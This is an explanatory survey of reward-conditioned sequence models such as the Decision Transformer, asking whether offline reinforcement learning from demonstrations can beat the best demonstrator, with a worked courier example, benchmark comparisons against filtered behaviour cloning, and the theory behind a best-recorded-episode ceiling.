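# Reward-conditioned and reward-maximising sequence models: can they surpass their demonstrators?

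## What is a reward-conditioned sequence model, and what would count as surpassing its demonstrators?

A reward-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns to act from recordings of other agents, such as game-playing programs, simulated robots and sometimes people. Each recording is labelled with the reward it earned. At run time the user specifies how much reward they want, and the network produces the kind of actions that went with that amount in the recordings. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). These models are appealing partly because expert demonstrations are scarce and mediocre ones are plentiful. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents them as a way to learn from suboptimal demonstrations or from demonstrations of related tasks.

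Whether such a network can do better than the agents it learned from depends on how it behaves when asked for high reward and on what "better" means. The word has at least five reasonable definitions here.

### Four recorded trips

Suppose a robot has to carry parcels from a depot to a customer across a river. On the first leg, it can reach the riverbank by road (2 points, because it is slow) or by a track (6 points). On the second leg, it can cross the river by bridge (2 points), ferry (4 points) or tunnel (7 points).

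In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation in which the courier has to choose, here the depot or the riverbank. An *action* is the choice, and the *reward* is the number of points that follows it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one complete attempt, written as a sequence of states, actions and rewards; papers also say "trajectory". Its *return* is the total reward, and the *return-to-go* at step $t$ is the reward still to come:

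$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

A courier who takes the track and then the bridge has a return-to-go of 8 at the depot and 2 at the riverbank.

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed record and can't try anything itself. The firm's record is four trips by two riders.

| Rider | First leg | Second leg | Return |
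|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | road (2) | bridge (2) | 4 |
| Ann | road (2) | ferry (4) | 6 |
| Ben | road (2) | ferry (4) | 6 |
| Ben | track (6) | bridge (2) | 8 |

Ann and Ben are the *demonstrators*. A demonstrator is any person, program or policy whose behaviour supplies the training data, and papers often use the term "behaviour policy" instead. Neither Ann nor Ben ever took the tunnel, so the record contains no information about it.

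The simplest way to learn from these trips is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that copies the recorded action in each state and ignores reward. The riders chose the road three times in four and split evenly between bridge and ferry. A clone does the same, so its expected return is 3 points for the first leg plus 3 for the second, or 6, the same as the riders' average. *Filtered behaviour cloning* copies only the highest-return episodes. If the firm keeps only the top trip, the robot always takes the track and the bridge and earns 8.

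*Return-conditioned supervised learning*, a name that comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, keeps every episode and gives the network the return as an extra input. Training minimises

$$-\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where $g$ is the return that followed and $\pi$ is the policy. With four trips the result amounts to a lookup table. At the depot, a return-to-go of 4 or 6 goes with the road and 8 goes with the track. At the riverbank, 2 goes with the bridge and 4 with the ferry.

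### Inside the Decision Transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, predicts the next item, or *token*, in a sequence from the tokens before it. Chen and colleagues turned each episode into such a sequence. Every step $t$ contributes three tokens, the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. Ben's second trip becomes 8, depot, track, 2, riverbank, bridge. The sequence uses returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because the user wants to steer the model by future reward, and a raw reward describes only what has already happened. This kind of transformer has a causal mask, which hides everything later in the sequence, so the return-to-go and the state must come before the action to influence it.

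The network's input is the last $K$ steps, which makes $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for most of their simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari video games. A separate linear layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector, though images go through a convolutional network instead. The model then adds a learned vector for the time step to each of that step's three tokens. The transformer is small compared with language models, with three layers for the robot tasks and six for Atari. At each state token, it predicts the action the demonstrator took. The loss is the mean squared error for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, and cross-entropy for discrete ones, averaged over the steps.

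That loss gives equal weight to an action from a trip worth 4 and one from a trip worth 8, so it doesn't favour good behaviour. The return-to-go only lets the network distinguish the two.

Most offline methods learn a *value function*, the expected future reward from a state or action, by *dynamic programming*, working backwards to compute each step's value from the next one's. When the next value is itself an estimate, this is called *bootstrapping*, and errors can compound. The Decision Transformer instead trains on sums of the recorded rewards, without learning a value function.

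At run time the model works in a loop:

1. The user sets a *target return*, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The network predicts an action from the target, the state and the recent history, and the robot carries it out.
3. The environment supplies a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target.
4. The reduced target and the new state join the sequence, the program drops anything older than $K$ steps, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

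With a target of 8, the courier robot takes the track and receives 6 points, which lowers the target to 2. It then takes the bridge and finishes the trip with 8 points. With a target of 6, it takes the road and the ferry. The target works much like a prompt to a language model, because it selects which part of the record the network should imitate.

The algorithm leaves the first target to the user, and practice varies. For most of the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues used roughly an expert's score, and for one they used half that. For Atari they used either about the highest return in the data or about five times as much. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users generally start above the theoretical maximum, although a target that is much too high or too low harms performance. This is slightly awkward for an offline method, since comparing several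 targets by running them requires the interaction that the offline setting forbids.

Earlier steps improve performance, at least in some tasks. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single step, the score on the game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. They guess that earlier steps help the network work out which demonstrator it is currently imitating. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that of the returns-to-go, only the latest matters, because the differences between successive ones are past rewards, which under standard assumptions add no useful information to the past states and actions.

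### From upside-down reinforcement learning to transformers

The idea predates the transformer version. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, December 2019) describes a method that takes reward as an input, through commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", whereas standard methods predict it. Any stretch of past experience is then a correct example of obeying the command to get exactly the reward it got in the time it took. A single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples, one for each pair of start and end points.

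The first experiments came from Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. For a small record their method is plain counting. Take all recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn $d$. The probability of action $a$, given that command, is the share of those segments that begin with $a$:

$$B(a, s, d, h) = \frac{N^a(s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)}$$

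This is the courier's lookup table with a time limit added. A neural network replaces the counting so that the agent can respond to commands that match no recorded segment. Srivastava and colleagues state explicitly that the method does not formally maximise expected return.

In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) arrived at nearly the same algorithm in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their explanation is probably the clearest: a mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. They conditioned one version on the return and another on the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the demonstrator's average in that state. The advantage version worked better. They also had the target multiply the signals in the network's intermediate layers, so that the network wouldn't ignore it.

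These 2019 agents learned online, alternating between supervised training and collecting new episodes. Srivastava and colleagues set the return commanded in new episodes between the average of the agent's best past returns and one standard deviation above it. An agent that improves this way benefits partly from new data, so its scores can't show what conditioning achieves on a fixed dataset.

The 2021 work trained models without collecting fresh data. It included the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine (2021) described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. The Trajectory Transformer predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and it plans by searching through predicted futures for those with the most reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude it from return-conditioned supervised learning for that reason.

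### Requesting a level and seeking the maximum

A *reward-conditioned* model aims for the return the user requests. If the user asks the courier robot for 4 points, it takes the road and the bridge. The only way to push the model towards higher returns is to set a high target, which Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call the "naive approach" to maximising return in *Reinformer*. A *reward-maximising* model searches for the maximum return as part of its training or its decoding, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into actions. The Trajectory Transformer does this through its search during decoding. *Reinformer* trains the network to predict the highest return-to-go that the record supports at each step, then conditions on that prediction.

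In the courier example, the highest recorded return-to-go at the depot is 8, so a maximising robot takes the track, as the conditioned robot did. At the riverbank, the conditioned robot has 2 points left on its target and takes the bridge. The maximising robot looks up the best return-to-go on record there, which is 4, and takes the ferry, earning 10 points in total.

The conditioned robot might also have earned 10 if the user had asked for 10. But no recorded trip earned that much, so the user would need to know in advance that 10 was possible, and the network would have to respond sensibly at the depot to a number that never appeared there in the recorded data.

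The Decision Transformer paper by Chen and colleagues contains both kinds of model. Its motivating toy problem is to find the shortest path through a network of 20 points, given only 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The trained model found paths close to the optimum and far better than the average walk, and 15.8% of its paths appeared in no recorded walk. In this experiment, though, the model generated its own returns-to-go, and a reward-maximising decoder weighted them heavily towards short paths. The paper's other experiments instead use a target return set by hand. The toy result is therefore evidence for the maximising kind of model, and little evidence about the version that most people mean by "Decision Transformer".

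### A ladder of five yardsticks

To judge whether a model has surpassed its demonstrators, researchers compare its *expected* return, which is its average over many runs, with some benchmark drawn from the demonstrators. A single good run is not enough evidence. On one trip in eight, the behaviour clone happens to combine the track and the ferry and earns 10, but its average return is still 6.

| | Yardstick | In the courier example |
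|---|---|---|
| 1 | The demonstrators' average | 6 |
| 2 | The best single demonstrator | 7 (Ben's average) |
| 3 | The best recorded episode | 8 (track, bridge) |
| 4 | The best stitched policy | 10 (track, ferry) |
| 5 | Behaviour using actions never recorded | up to 13 (track, tunnel) |

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) gave formal definitions of two of these in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Write $J(\hat\pi)$ for the expected return of the learned policy and $J(\tau)$ for the return of a recorded episode $\tau$ in the dataset $D$. The policy goes beyond the demonstrator if

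$$J(\hat\pi) > \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D} J(\tau)$$

and beyond the best demonstration if $J(\hat\pi) > \max_{\tau \in D} J(\tau)$. Brown and colleagues were studying imitation without reward labels, but the definitions carry over unchanged.

The demonstrators' average can be very easy to beat. One common type of benchmark dataset, "medium-expert", mixes equal amounts of experience from an expert policy and from a policy that scores about a third as well. A model that only learns to imitate the expert's half comfortably beats the average without surpassing the expert. This is why the comparison is with the best single demonstrator. When the data are the training history of one learning algorithm, each successive version of the algorithm counts as a demonstrator, and the model has to beat the best version, which is usually one of the last.

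In a deterministic environment, a policy can match the best recorded episode by selection and copying alone, as filtered behaviour cloning does, but beating that episode takes more. The order of the rungs in the table can change if luck affects outcomes. The best recorded episode may then owe its return to an accident that no policy can reliably repeat, so its return can exceed that of the best stitched policy.

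The *best stitched policy* is the best policy that uses only recorded actions in recorded states. *Stitching* means joining good parts of different episodes, here Ben's track and the ferry that both riders took on other trips. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, a value-learning method restricted to recorded actions in recorded states will match or outperform the demonstrator from any recorded state.

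Fujimoto and colleagues also explain why the top rung is so hard to reach offline. A learned value function gives estimates even for actions that nobody took, and those estimates can be wildly wrong. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimates, and without new data nothing corrects them. In one experiment, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them acted in the environment to collect it. The other agent did worse in every trial. When actions are continuous, such as forces on a joint, this rung has no sharp boundary because almost no action recurs exactly, so what matters is how far an action lies from the recorded ones.

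In the courier example, a robot that correctly guesses that the tunnel is open earns 13. If the tunnel were closed, the same guess would leave the parcel on the wrong side of the river. The four recorded trips would be the same in either case, so the robot can't learn from them whether the tunnel is open.

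## Do these models beat their training data on standard benchmarks?

On standard benchmarks, these models usually beat the demonstrators' average, often beat the best single demonstrator, and hardly ever beat the best recorded episode. Working this out takes some arithmetic, because papers usually compare the models with other algorithms and give little information about how well the training data scored.

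### The D4RL datasets

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of offline benchmarks introduced by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *D4RL*. Its most popular tasks involve three simulated robots that have to run forwards: HalfCheetah, Hopper (which has one leg) and Walker2d (which has two). The demonstrators are versions of an agent trained by soft actor-critic, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Each robot has three main datasets:

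- *Medium* holds a million steps from a partly trained agent.
- *Medium-replay* holds everything that happened during training until the agent reached that level, including its clumsy early attempts.
- *Medium-expert*, the half-and-half mixture mentioned earlier, adds a million steps from a fully trained agent to the medium data.

Fu and colleagues put all returns on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

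A random agent scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, but a different expert supplied the data. The expert episodes for Hopper average about 108, so a model can score 105 and still be worse than its best demonstrator.

In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) trained models on expert data from D4RL's four-legged Ant robot and got scores of around 120, but the expert's own episodes probably score above 120 too. According to the dataset statistics in *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023), a return of 4,187 on Ant converts to a score of 107, and Caunhye and Jeewa describe the expert's returns as closer to 6,000. The scale is a simpler explanation for scores above 100 than the one they give, which is that the models learned movement patterns better than the demonstrations.

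### Placing the 2021 scores on the ladder

*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) reports the average and best returns of the running datasets in raw points. The table below converts these returns to the D4RL scale and lists them next to Chen and colleagues' scores for the original Decision Transformer, which are averages over three random seeds (independent training runs).

| Dataset | Average episode | Best demonstrator | Best episode | Decision Transformer |
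|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 44.3 | 99.6 | 67.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.1 | 62.1 | 92.0 | 74.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | about 41 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | about 44 | 98.7 | 82.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | about 62 | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 88.1 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
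| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 108.5 | 116.1 | 107.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 107.1 | 109.1 | 108.1 |

The medium data come from one policy, so their average is also the best demonstrator's average. For medium-replay, the best demonstrator is roughly the last version of the agent, which is the medium agent. *Skill Decision Transformer* lists converted figures for five of the nine datasets, which agree with the figures here except that its Hopper medium-replay average is 17, probably because it counts fewer episodes.

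The Decision Transformer beat the average episode on all nine datasets. It beat the best demonstrator on six, although the margin was only one point on Walker2d medium-expert and within the noise on Walker2d medium-replay. It never beat the best recorded episode. Its strongest result was on Hopper medium-replay, where it trained on mostly very poor episodes and scored almost twice as high as the best agent that produced them.

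The medium results are weak evidence for reward conditioning, because plain behaviour cloning also beat the demonstrator there. On the three medium datasets, Chen and colleagues' clone and the Decision Transformer both averaged 61.4, while the demonstrator averaged 49. The clone was trained without rewards, so reward conditioning can't explain its gain. A more likely explanation is that soft actor-critic agents deliberately add some randomness to their actions, and a network trained on squared error learns the average action without the randomness.

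The headline claim in 2021 compared the Decision Transformer with other algorithms. It averaged 74.7 across the nine datasets, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-learning method that deliberately keeps its estimates low for actions that aren't in the data. But Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper instead of running it themselves, and the lead disappeared in a later rerun.

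### Filtered behaviour cloning as the control

Filtered behaviour cloning is the natural control for these results because it only imitates the good episodes. If it scores as well as the Decision Transformer, selecting those episodes can explain the whole gain.

Chen and colleagues compared their Decision Transformer with clones trained on the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of the data, ranked by episode return. They used eight datasets, the medium and medium-replay sets for the three running robots and for a simulated reaching task. The clone of the top 10% averaged 56.7, and the clone of all the data averaged 39.5. They report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, but the eight scores they print average 54.9. On these datasets, selecting the top 10% raised the clone's average by about 17 points, and the rest of the Decision Transformer's method added nothing on average.

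Chen and colleagues replied that filtered cloning isn't a realistic method, because finding the right percentage of the data to keep requires trying several in the environment. That is a fair objection to using it in practice, but it can still serve as a diagnostic. The Decision Transformer also requires choosing a number, the target return.

Key-to-Door, a small grid world, is a starker example. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The training data come from random play, which succeeds 3.1% of the time.

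| Training data | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Plain cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

Going from 3.1% to 94.6% is a large improvement on the demonstrator and easily passes the first two yardsticks. But 10,000 random episodes should contain about 310 successes, and the filtered clone, which was trained only on those, did equally well. Neither method could beat the best recorded episode, because a success is the maximum score. The experiment does show an advantage over value learning. CQL has to carry the reward back through the empty room one step at a time, whereas the other two methods use the outcome of the whole episode.

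Atari was the exception in 2021. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps per game, 1% of the experience a game-playing agent had gathered during training. As before, a professional player scores 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning | Best filtered clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 108.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 72.7 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

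The Decision Transformer won on three of the four games, though its Breakout score varied by about 97 points between seeds. Filtering the data lowered scores on every game, and the Pong clone trained on only 10% of the data scored 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that discarding 60% to 90% of the data hurts performance when data are scarce, whereas the Decision Transformer can use every episode to improve its generalisation, including episodes whose returns are far from the one requested.

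These Atari scores are hard to compare with the demonstrators' returns. Judging by the target returns that Chen and colleagues used, the best recorded return on Qbert was about 500, yet plain cloning averaged 2,464 raw points, so the two figures are evidently measured differently. Plain cloning is a rough stand-in for the demonstrators' average, and by that measure the Decision Transformer beat the average on Breakout and Pong, and perhaps on Seaquest. The paper doesn't support a stronger claim for these games.

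### When is the Decision Transformer the better choice?

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and plain cloning under many conditions, with five seeds each. On the nine D4RL datasets, CQL scored 83.6 and the Decision Transformer scored 77.5, reversing the 2021 ranking.

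They then made the rewards sparse by moving each episode's entire return to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. CQL's score fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, at 76.6. They also used Robomimic, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. With sparse rewards and data generated by a partly trained agent, the Decision Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 57% for plain cloning and 30% for CQL. They concluded that the Decision Transformer is the best of the three when rewards are sparse or the data are poor.

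By contrast, plain cloning did best on all eight Robomimic datasets recorded by people operating the arm. On data from a single skilled operator, it succeeded 91% of the time, against 83% for the Decision Transformer. On data from the least skilled group, the figures were 60% and 52%. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that these datasets are good enough to imitate but too small for sequence modelling. The reward may also be a factor. It is a fixed amount given at the end of each recording, so the return barely distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones, and the model has little to condition on.

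The main gap in this study is that its headline tables compare the Decision Transformer with a clone trained on the whole dataset, good and bad episodes together, which is easy to beat whenever the data are mixed. In a separate experiment, Bhargava and colleagues did train clones on the best portions of the D4RL data, and cloning worked best on the top 20% to 40%. They didn't repeat this in the sparse-reward comparison, where they recommended the Decision Transformer most strongly.

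In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) copied Bhargava and colleagues' sparse-reward setup and added a filtered clone with a small two-layer network. For D4RL, they fixed the filter at the top 10% of episodes in advance, which answers the objection that the percentage needs tuning. For Robomimic, they kept only the successful episodes.

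| Sparse-reward benchmark | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | Filtered Decision Transformer | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, nine datasets | 78.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, two tasks | 89% | 86% | 91% | 45% |

The filtered clone scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and both Robomimic tasks, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. But its average lead on D4RL is under three points, the spread between seeds is about six, and most of the lead comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay (93.5 against 71.6). It is safer to call the result a tie, which still means the Decision Transformer showed no clear advantage over the filtered clone.

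Omori and colleagues explain the tie with a thought experiment. If the state contains everything relevant about the past, the transformer's memory doesn't help, and a Decision Transformer without returns would be a behaviour clone. Adding a return that arrives only at the end just marks each episode as good or bad, which a filter also does. Caunhye and Jeewa's Ant experiments fit this account quite well. In their sparse version, the top quarter of episodes earned 1 and the rest earned 0. On medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer scored 120.6 with these sparse rewards and 90.2 with the full rewards, but Caunhye and Jeewa did not test a filtered clone.

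The filtered clone and the Decision Transformer reach about the same level, and both beat the best single demonstrator on most of the D4RL datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, Omori and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored 93.7 and the filtered clone 93.0, while the best recorded episode scored 92.9. On Walker2d medium-expert, the clone scored 109.2 against a best episode of 109.1. Differences this small are noise, so these results amount to matching the best episode. Copying can do that but tends not to do better, for reasons the next section explains.

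Omori and colleagues also argue that the Decision Transformer is rarely preferable for robot tasks in which the network receives measurements instead of images. The half of their argument about dense rewards is weaker because it relies on earlier papers, not their own experiments.

### A benchmark of 160,000 policies

The comparisons so far involve a handful of datasets and lightly tuned models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL, with around 200 hyperparameter settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. They define a score of 0 as random play and 1 as the dataset's average return, so any score above 1 passes the first yardstick.

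The table gives interquartile means, which are averages taken after dropping the top and bottom quarter of scores.

| Collection | Datasets | Plain cloning | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (simulated robots, mostly locomotion) | 28 | 1.020 | 1.028 | 1.027 |
| Atari | 52 | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.840 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 0.222 | 0.246 | 0.558 |
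| Adroit (a robot hand) | 12 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm and appliances) | 3 | 1.735 | 1.692 | 1.909 |

On the MuJoCo tasks, the typical Decision Transformer beats its demonstrators' average by less than 3%, and so does a plain clone. Each of these datasets comes from a single version of an agent, so there are few bad episodes to filter out, and the large gains seen on medium-replay don't appear. On Atari, AntMaze and Adroit, the typical Decision Transformer scores below its training data's average. Kitchen scores are far above the data's average, but a clone that ignores reward also scores 1.7 times the average, so most of the gain doesn't come from asking for a high return.

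The Atari result also counts against the 2021 explanation that scarce data favours the Decision Transformer. Omi and colleagues' Atari datasets hold 100,000 steps per game, a fifth of what Chen and colleagues used, so by that explanation the Decision Transformer should have done even better on them. Instead it did worse than both filtered and plain cloning. The datasets also differ in how they were collected, since Chen and colleagues sampled an agent's whole training history and Omi and colleagues used a "medium" collection, but it still isn't safe to assume that small datasets generally favour the Decision Transformer.

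Filtered cloning doesn't always match the Decision Transformer, which scored more than twice as high on AntMaze. Both scored well below the demonstrators there. The best method on that dataset (0.878) was ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions and ignores reward. ACT also came first across all the continuous-control datasets.

Rankings like these depend heavily on which datasets a study includes. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 datasets, the winner differed from the full benchmark's winner 20% to 25% of the time, and they found a set of 10 on which the Decision Transformer came first by a clear margin. The 2021 comparison used only nine D4RL datasets, and Omori and colleagues used 11 datasets. Omi and colleagues also found that hyperparameters mattered more than random seeds in 92% of cases, so the error bars in the older papers, which reflect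 only seeds, are probably too narrow. Their scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because they average the best quarter of settings, chosen by running the policies in the environment.

### Does the transformer learn from poor episodes?

Defenders of the Decision Transformer usually argue that it learns from episodes that a filter would discard. A bad episode still contains information about how the robot's joints respond or what to do after a stumble, and the return label lets the network distinguish it from good behaviour.

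There is some evidence that these models can beat their training data. Bhargava and colleagues found that adding lower-return episodes to the training set never hurt the Decision Transformer, while it sometimes hurt CQL and badly hurt behaviour cloning. Mixing in an equal amount of random behaviour lowered the Decision Transformer's score by less than 10%. These results show that it can tolerate bad data, which is weaker than showing that it benefits from bad data.

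For the more direct test, Omori and colleagues trained a filtered Decision Transformer on the same top episodes as the clone. It scored 72.9 on D4RL, below the 75.4 of the version trained on all episodes, and they take this as a sign that the Decision Transformer does learn from low-quality episodes. The largest drop was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, from 93.7 to 78.2, with a spread of 20 points between seeds. But on Robomimic the filtered version did better, at 91% against 86%.

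Even on D4RL, a small network trained on the top 10% of episodes outscored both transformers. The poor episodes may therefore help the transformers by giving them the amount of data they need. Consistent with this, Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data multiplied the average score on Atari by 2.5, while a larger network trained on the same data didn't help.

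## Why is the best recorded episode usually the ceiling?

On the nine D4RL running datasets, the original Decision Transformer often beat its best demonstrator but never the best recorded episode. The mathematical reason is that return-conditioned training, given unlimited data from a deterministic environment, converges to a policy that amounts to replaying the demonstrators' successes.

### What the model learns from unlimited data

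With unlimited data and a large enough network, the model learns the true frequency $P_\beta(a \mid s, g)$ with which the demonstrator's policy $\beta$ took action $a$ in state $s$ when the return $g$ followed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite that frequency:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The model's probability of taking an action in a given state is the demonstrator's probability of taking it, multiplied by how much more likely the requested return $g$ is after that action than in that state overall. So the model copies the demonstrator, but with a shift towards actions that tended to precede that return. An action the demonstrator never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever the target.

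Suppose a rider at a junction turns left on 90% of trips and right on the other 10%. The rider earns 10 points after 5% of left turns and 60% of right turns, and nothing otherwise. The rider therefore earns 10 points on 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 10.5% of trips, an average of 1.05 points per trip.

| Action | Rider's frequency | Chance of 10 points afterwards | Reweighting factor | Model's frequency when the target is 10 |
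|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.105 = 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.105 = 5.71 | 0.57 |

The model still goes left 43% of the time, although going right is twelve times as likely to lead to 10 points. Whether this matters depends on why left turns usually failed. In a deterministic environment, they failed because the rider made poor choices later. The model also conditions those later choices on the target, so it avoids the poor ones and earns 10 points by either route. If the failures were due to luck, the model would average about 3.6 points, compared with 6 for always going right.

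### The 2022 theorem

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turned this reasoning into a guarantee. Consider episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $f(s)$ be the target the model uses in state $s$. They make three assumptions:

1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the demonstrators achieve the target with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
2. *Near-determinism.* After any action in any state, the reward or the next state departs from its usual value with probability at most $\epsilon$.
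3. *Consistency.* The target falls by exactly the reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The Decision Transformer's run-time loop does this.

Under these assumptions, the model's expected return $J(\pi_f)$ falls short of the average target by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

If the environment is deterministic, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model earns exactly the return the user asked for. If the user also asks for the best possible return, and the demonstrators sometimes achieve it, the model is optimal.

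The guarantee weakens quickly once there is any randomness. For episodes of 100 steps and a target that the demonstrators hit 1% of the time, the bound is about a million times $\epsilon$. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about one step in 10,000 deviates from its deterministic outcome. Some of this sensitivity is real, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed problems where the shortfall is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor.

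The proof multiplies the model's action probabilities along an episode. In a deterministic environment, the chance of earning the full target after an action equals the chance of earning the remaining target from the next state. The numerator at each step therefore cancels the denominator at the next one, which leaves

$$P_{\pi_f}(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(g = f(s_1) \mid s_1)}$$

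for action sequences that earn exactly $f(s_1)$, and zero for all others. In other words, the model reproduces the demonstrator's own episodes, restricted to those that hit the target, in their original proportions.

### From the theorem to the ceiling

A target has return coverage only if the demonstrators sometimes achieve it. In a deterministic environment, a model given a covered target earns that amount, so it can't earn more than the demonstrators' best episode from the same starting state. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* The recorded episodes in their small example earned 75, 80 and 81, so no target above 81 is covered in that example, although a mixture of the recorded actions would earn more.

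Return conditioning can beat the average score of the policy that generated the data. The rider above averages 1.05 points, and the conditioned model earns 10. The theorem only rules out beating the best recorded episode, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they also describe return conditioning as unable to outperform that policy.

With unlimited data, though, this ceiling can be very high. A single demonstrator whose choices depend only on the current state will eventually produce every combination of its own actions by chance. In a deterministic environment, the best recorded episode is then as good as the best stitched policy. Several demonstrators with different habits, however, may never produce the right combination, no matter how long they continue. In practice the data is finite, and good combinations can be extremely rare.

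In a task with 20 steps, where the right action at each step earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing, a demonstrator who chooses by coin toss averages about 10 points per episode. The best of 1,000 episodes is likely to score about 17. A policy that stitches together the right actions from different episodes earns 20, but the demonstrator produces a perfect episode only about once in a million attempts.

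Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, tested the ceiling in a simulated maze. Half of their recorded episodes reached the goal by a detour, and the other half set off along the direct route but stopped partway. The average return was 40.7 and the best was 71.8. The Decision Transformer scored 57.2 and a policy cloned from the top 10% of episodes scored 54.0, both above the average and below the best. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which trains on stitched episodes from a learned simulator, scored 91.5, so much higher returns were possible in the maze.

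### How many episodes a better target can cost

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example with four states in which learning from a good target takes an enormous amount of data. At the start, the demonstrator chooses between two branches with equal probability. On the good branch, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the demonstrator takes it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the right action earns half a point, and the demonstrator takes it half the time. After one wrong action on either branch, the demonstrator earns nothing more.

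To score $k$ points on the good branch, the demonstrator needs $k$ right actions in a row, which happens with probability $0.1^k$. On the poor branch it needs $2k$, which happens with probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Each extra point therefore makes success ten times rarer on the good branch but only four times rarer on the poor one. As the user raises the target, the model becomes more likely to choose the poor branch, until the target passes $H/2$, the maximum score on that branch. The model chooses the good branch only for targets above $H/2$, which the demonstrator reaches at most once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or once in ten billion with 20 steps.

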